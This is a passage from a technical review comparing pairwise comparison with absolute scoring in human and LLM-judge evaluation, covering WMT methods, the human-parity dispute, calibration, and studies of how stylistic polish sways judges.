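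As systems improved, direct assessment sometimes scored good human translations below machine ones. In 2021, WMT introduced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark each error with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. The 2024 campaign moved to error span annotation, a cheaper method in which raters highlight errors and then give an overall mark from 0 to 100. Raters using either method work from the source text instead of a reference. WMT never went back to ranking, but its raters now look for specific errors before a translation gets a score.

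#### The dispute over human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. Raters who scored the translations by direct assessment had found no significant difference between them. Later that year, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk) and *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues) re-evaluated the system with relative ranking, and both concluded that the human translations were better. No rater in the three studies had a separate reference, because the human translation was one of the candidates.

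It is tempting to credit ranking with finding a difference that scoring had missed, but a lot else changed:

| | Hassan and colleagues | Läubli and colleagues | Toral and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | Marks from 0 to 100 | Choice between two, ties allowed | Ranking of three |
| Raters | Bilingual crowd workers | Professional translators | Professional translators and non-experts |
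| Context | Single sentences | Single sentences or whole documents | Sentences in their original order |
| Chinese text | Half of it translated from English | Originally Chinese | Both kinds, analysed separately |

Läubli and colleagues' experiment helps to separate these causes because it kept the ranking method fixed and varied the context. When the translators judged the adequacy of single sentences, they had no significant preference, which matches the result from Hassan's raters, who gave marks. When they read whole documents, they preferred the human translation. For adequacy, then, the difference came from the context rather than from ranking alone. Toral and colleagues found that the text's original language also mattered, and that the evidence against parity was clearest for articles first written in Chinese.

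#### A side-by-side study

Song and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. Professional translators judged news translations from pairs of systems of similar quality, and the same three people judged each translation under three methods. They saw the source text and its context but no reference. The researchers converted every result into better, worse or equal before calculating Krippendorff's alpha, so the figures are comparable:

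| Method | Chinese–English | English–German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Asking raters only to choose the better translation barely improved agreement. Agreement improved most when raters still marked errors in detail but saw both translations together. They became much more consistent about errors that occurred in both translations. For Chinese–English, they marked the same words in both 67.5% of the time, up from 26.8% when they saw one translation at a time. This is roughly what a positive r in Thurstone's formula describes, because a rater who notices something in one text tends to notice it in the other.

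Consistency improved even for pairs of translations that the raters hadn't seen together, so part of the gain may come from practice or a lasting change in their standards. The one-at-a-time marks came from 2023 and the rest from 2024, which makes small differences hard to interpret. All three methods ranked the Chinese–English systems in the same order, and choosing between translations cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

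### Model judges under both protocols

The most striking result in favour of comparing comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which aimed to estimate how capable a new model is from questions so easy that the best earlier models all get them right. A judge compared transcripts and decided which model was more capable. It had no reference solution and saw only correct solutions, so it had to rely on how each model reached its answer. The models' true capabilities were measured on a separate set of harder questions.

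The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The baseline assigns every new model the average capability of the earlier ones.

| Domain | Baseline | Scoring | Comparing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| Average | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

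Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 0.5 units for comparing and 1.0 for scoring. The late-2025 models spanned about two units in coding, so the smaller error from comparing is a large improvement.

On one physics question, for example, the judge gave both GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 a 6 out of 10. When it compared the two solutions directly, it picked GLM-5.2's in both orders because GLM-5.2 had derived the result instead of just recalling it. The judge did not detect a mistake in that derivation.

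Comparing gave the judge far more evidence than scoring did. The judge compared each new model with seven or eight earlier ones, and also compared the earlier ones with one another. With eight models in each group, all answering correctly, one item takes 184 comparisons but only 16 scores. The scoring scale was also a poor fit, since it put the top 1% of people at 6 and left only four marks for anything beyond human experts. Even with these advantages, comparing had the higher error among the early-2026 models in science (0.25, against 0.20 for scoring) and maths (0.57, against 0.20).

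Comparing also did better than scoring in other studies, by varying amounts. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites work by Raina and Gales in which ChatGPT-3.5 estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.404 with the true difficulty when it compared questions and 0.183 when it rated them individually. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), judges predicted people's emotional ratings of news items from their profiles. A scale built from five judges' comparisons ordered pairs correctly 2.0 to 5.6 points more often than direct scoring did. Using five judges explains only part of this gain, because the panel did at most 2.0 points better than either of two single judges that also made comparisons.

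In the legal survey, attorneys' pairwise judgements recovered the order of several quality levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. A GPT-5.4 grader also came closer to the attorneys' order when it compared answers than when it scored them. On US law exams, however, a pairwise judge with a rubric only matched ordinary rubric scoring.

Other studies found little difference between comparing and scoring. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted scores into preferences and found no significant difference in agreement with people, even though many judges gave every reply the same score, which reduces their kappa to zero. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, tested judges on 100 pairs of Romanian answers per criterion, without a reference reply. On relevance, Gemini 2.5 Pro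 agreed with people more often when comparing answers than when scoring them (90% to 83%), but not on faithfulness to a source (85% to 86%). Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people slightly more often when scoring, on both criteria. With 100 pairs, even the seven-point gap could be chance. The human labels were also forced choices, which may favour a judge that answers in the same form.

When head-to-head comparisons and rubric scores produce different rankings, they tend to disagree about models ranked close together. In *Before the Action* (2026), which had no single correct answer to compare with, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.52 to 0.82, depending on the domain, so they agreed on the order of roughly 76% to 91% of pairs. But Claude Opus 4.6 dropped out of the top two in three domains when the judge used a rubric. In the scientific domains, 95% to 98% of scores were 4 or higher on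 a five-point scale, so small differences decided the order.

### Whether scoring can catch up

If comparing works better because marks are noisy, badly placed on the scale or too coarse, then averaging, calibration or a better rubric might make scoring work as well. WMT's direct assessment relied on averaging and calibration. The study of model capabilities also averaged each model's marks over up to 100 items and fitted them to the known capabilities of earlier models, but scoring still did much worse overall. A straight-line fit can correct for a judge that is too generous, but it can't recover differences that the marks don't reflect.

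*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best evidence for calibration. GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with no reference review. It either scored each paper from 1 to 10 or compared papers in pairs, and an Elo system like the one used in chess turned the comparisons into ratings. The researchers then rescaled the Elo ratings to run from 1 to 10 and counted a paper as accepted if it got at least a 6.

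| | Scoring | Comparing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with reviewers, 232 papers | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Share of the weaker papers rejected, 232 papers | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Kappa with reviewers' decisions, 11,513 papers | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Same kappa, with adjusted thresholds | 0.112 | 0.079 |

Scoring ordered the papers about as well as comparing did. Its result in the second row is poor because the judge gave nearly every paper a 6 or more. When Huang and Zhou moved each method's threshold so that it rejected 59.5% of the papers, the same share as the reviewers, scoring did slightly better than comparing with 24% as many calls. Comparing's advantage in the second row had come mostly from the stretching, which forces some papers to the bottom of the scale no matter how highly the judge would rate them.

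This calibration needs the true rejection rate, which a conference would have to estimate. The reviewers also gave marks rather than preferences, which may favor scoring. Calibration can't separate ties, and 87 of the 232 papers shared the top mark, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing the best few. Showing the judge three similar papers with their known scores lowered the correlation to 0.369, probably because those papers covered too little of the scale.

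Better instructions can also help. Anand rescored MT-Bench with the benchmark's own prompt, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and supplies reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. The ceiling for one judge rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same systems, items and judges. The instructions, scale and reference answers all changed together, so we can't attribute the gain to the reference answers alone.

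Having a reference barely narrowed the gap between comparing and scoring in the averages that Shi and colleagues reported for 11 judges. Comparing was more accurate by 5.9 percentage points without a reference and by 5.5 points with one. A reference could be expected to help scoring more than that, because a judge that scores reply A against Nadia's message already has two texts, one of which shows what full marks look like. Ties on the 1-to-5 scale may account for some of comparing's lead. A judge can give both A and another reply a 4 because they omit Nadia's sister, yet still pick the one that sounds more like her when comparing them.

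## Does comparison magnify superficial differences?

The main argument for scoring is that comparison can draw a judge's attention to the wrong things. Placing two texts side by side makes their differences stand out, and a judge that has to pick a winner gives weight to the most visible ones, which are often superficial. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an interviewer who needs a research engineer but picks the more fluent speaker over the candidate with stronger technical skills.

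Suppose someone adds a new reply to the lake example:

- L: "What a lovely idea, and thank you so much for thinking of me! Sadly I'm working all weekend, but I hope you have a wonderful time."

L gets a 3 under the lake rubric because it declines but gives the wrong reason and doesn't suggest Sunday. Reply A gets a 4. But A looks short and a little abrupt next to L, and a judge might pick L for its warmth.

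Say reply A leads by 2 points on content and reply L leads by 3 points on polish. A judge that gives polish a weight of 0.3 puts A ahead by 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 points. If comparing the replies raises that weight to 0.8, L wins by 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 points. The argument depends on this increase, because a judge that gave polish too much weight under both protocols would be biased for some reason other than comparison.

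### Evidence from people

Comparison changes what people give weight to, but it doesn't always give superficial differences more weight. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment, also about hiring, in which participants decided what salary to offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9.

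| Participants saw | Offer to the experienced candidate | Offer to the candidate with better grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Only one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Anyone can tell that 4.9 out of 5 is a good average, but few people know whether 70 programs is a lot until they see someone with 10. Hsee and colleagues conclude that comparison gives more weight to whatever is hard to judge alone. Hsee (1998) found the same effect with dinnerware. People valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately.

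Polish is easy to judge in a single text, so by this account it should affect scores more than comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report a similar pattern for chatbot answers, where people sometimes rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two. In the comparisons, which people and GPT-3.5-Turbo made without a reference, the preferred answers were also no longer than the rejected ones on average.

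Reversals like these undermine the general claim that comparison favours superficial features, though Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that they don't show whether either way of judging is reliable.

Model judges don't all favour the same superficial features. *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on answers with added filler, apparently without a reference. Three preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

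### Adding polish to the losing answer

The most quoted figures come from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025). They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, more complex or more flattering style. The rewrite was supposed to keep the factual content, including any errors, unchanged. The judges, who saw no reference, then evaluated the pair again, either by comparing the answers in both orders, with ties allowed, or by scoring each from 1 to 7.

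On average, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared answers and 9% when they scored them. The first two columns below give these flip rates for each judge. The last two come from a second dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, whose 400 prompts have formatting rules that a program can check, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs". They show how often the judges called a tie when both answers followed every rule.

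| Judge | Flips, comparing | Flips, scoring | Ties, comparing | Ties, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

A tie was the right answer on those pairs, so scoring did much better there. But a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will also have a low flip rate, whether or not polish affects it.

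A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the original winner leads by between 0 and 1 point, with every gap equally likely, and the rewrite adds 0.3 points to the loser under either protocol. The rewritten answer then overtakes the winner on 30% of pairs, and a judge that always picks a winner reverses its choice on all of them. A judge that gives whole-number scores puts the rewritten answer ahead only when the boundary between two scores falls between the two answers, which happens on 4.5% of pairs. The first rate is more than six times the second, even though the judge gives polish the same weight both times. The rates in the study differ fourfold.

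Coarse marks could therefore explain the whole gap, but it isn't clear that they do. Tripathi and colleagues describe averaging the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, which would rarely produce an exact tie. The high tie rates suggest that they rounded the averages or used whole marks at some stage. If the flip rates come from unrounded averages, coarseness explains much less of the gap.

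Some of the flips may also have little to do with the added style. Assertiveness, complexity and flattery are quite different, yet they flipped 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of comparisons. Perhaps almost any rewrite by a strong model would have flipped about as many, especially when the original came from a weak model such as Alpaca-13B. The study didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have tested this.

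Another experiment in the same study supports the argument better. The researchers paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made only the bad answer more assertive. When Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B compared the answers, their accuracy fell sharply, mainly on pairs where the bad answer broke one or two rules. When the models scored the answers instead, their accuracy barely changed. Coarse scores can't explain this, because scoring counts as correct only when the good answer receives the higher score. If the assertive tone had affected both protocols equally, scoring would have lost accuracy too.

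A ranking can resist polish and still be inaccurate. Tripathi and colleagues also ranked the six models behind the MT-Bench answers, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed sharply in the ranking based on comparisons and moved less in the one based on scores. But before the change, the score-based ranking already had GPT-4 in the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B.

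### Pairs with a misleading answer

Jeong and colleagues tested the argument on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. They used MT-Bench for ordinary answers. The judges saw no reference in either case. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate scoring was than comparing:

| Judge | Misleading pairs | MT-Bench |
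| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +16.3 | −9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12.8 | +12.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +10.0 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4 | +5.0 | −13.3 |
| GPT-4o | +1.9 | −17.1 |

Scoring did better than comparing on the misleading pairs with all five judges, but with GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, the difference was about six pairs out of 319. On ordinary answers, comparing did better with every judge except Llama.

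The MT-Bench column is somewhat unfair to scoring, because the judges gave whole-number scores there but probability-weighted averages on the misleading pairs. Jeong and colleagues therefore tested four of the judges on a third set, of 358 ordinary pairs, using weighted averages for scoring. Comparison still did better, by 3.6 points with GPT-4o and 12.3 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. This doesn't prove that judges look deeper when they compare. In ordinary pairs the better answer is often also the more polished one, so a judge that relied on polish would do well.

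The earlier study of model capabilities is a stronger counterexample, because comparison there revealed the difference between deriving a result and recalling it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100, apparently without a reference, but used only about 20 different values and gave two responses the same score 67% of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison recovered differences that the tied scores had missed.

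To find out why comparing failed on the misleading pairs, Jeong and colleagues had a judge list each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it picked. This suggests that the judge often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight, as the argument predicts. A similar count for scoring would strengthen the evidence, since a judge that has to list weaknesses will find some in almost any text.

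### Analysing each text alone first

Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy called PrePair, which works in two steps:

1. The judge sees the instruction and one answer, and writes an analysis of it. It does the same for the other answer in a separate prompt.
2. The judge sees both answers and both analyses, and picks the better answer.

In one of their examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged two answers to a request for "an example" of artificial intelligence. The first listed many applications and the second described a robot vacuum cleaner. In an ordinary comparison, the model praised the first answer's breadth and picked it. When it analysed the answers separately, it noted that the first gave several examples instead of one, and picked the second.

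The paper reports an average gain of 24.48% on the misleading pairs, but this is the average of six judges' relative improvements. In percentage points, the average gain is 11.1:

| Judge | Ordinary comparison | Both analyses in one prompt | PrePair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
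| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

In the middle column, the judge writes the same kind of analyses with both answers in view. Writing these analyses accounts for about 3 of the 11 points, so most of the gain comes from keeping the answers apart. That supports the argument from salience, at least for weaker judges, but separating the answers made no difference for GPT-4o.

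*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested PrePair on 25 open-weight judges. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8% on the misleading pairs, but fell from 66.0% to 63.8% on summaries written to detailed instructions. The average gain over four datasets was 1.7 points. PrePair had the highest average of 15 methods, but ranked seventh when each method used the judge that suited it best.

Each text takes one extra call to analyze. An experimenter can reuse the analysis across comparisons, so ranking 20 imitations of Nadia would take 20 analyses in addition to the comparisons. The results so far give little reason to add the analyses when the judge is strong.

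### Whether a reference weakens the effect

A reference could weaken the effect by showing the judge which differences matter. With Nadia's message in the prompt, the family move and the suggestion of Sunday clearly favour A. L's warmth may count against it, because Nadia's own message is short and contains no thanks. Polish matters when the task is to imitate someone's style, but whether it brings a reply closer to that style depends on the reference.

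The reference should also help with scoring, because it gives the judge the kind of standard that people in the hiring study lacked when they saw only one candidate. Ranking and scoring may then depend on more similar features of the text.

No published study seems to have tested this directly by adding superficial features to the same texts and measuring their effect on both protocols, with and without a reference. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who ran both protocols on LLMBar-Adversarial. These are averages over their 11 open-weight judges:

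| Protocol | No reference | With GPT-4o's reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing | 61.7% | 74.9% |
| Scoring | 65.0% | 71.7% |

Scoring led by 3.3 points without a reference, and comparing led by 3.2 with one. This would fit the idea that a reference reduces the influence of superficial differences, but the instructions changed as well. With the researchers' own prompt, which asks for a brief answer without verbose explanation, comparing reached 67.8% without a reference. They didn't try a similar prompt for scoring without a reference, so we can't tell from the table how much of the reversal comes from the reference.

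Another pair of their results comes from prompts with more similar instructions. Adding a reference to the earlier comparison prompt, with little advice on how to use it, raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the misleading pairs and by an average of only 0.9 on the other four datasets. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with gains of 4.5 points on the misleading pairs and about 0.5 on the other three datasets. The two studies share researchers, datasets and some judges, so the second adds less evidence than an independent study would.

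The reference helped most on pairs where appearances were misleading, but it may have done so by giving the judge the right answer rather than by changing how much weight the judge gave to polish. The gain may also have been larger on those pairs because they left more room for improvement.

The stronger judges showed little effect to remove. Averaged over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from about 85% to 87% for comparing and from 84% to 87% for scoring.

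IFEval-TweakSet would suit a direct test because a program can check which answer is right. An experimenter could repeat the test with assertive rule-breaking answers, but also give the judge a plainly worded reference answer that follows all the rules. If the assertive tone then lowered comparison accuracy by less than before, while scoring stayed steady, the reference would have weakened the effect.
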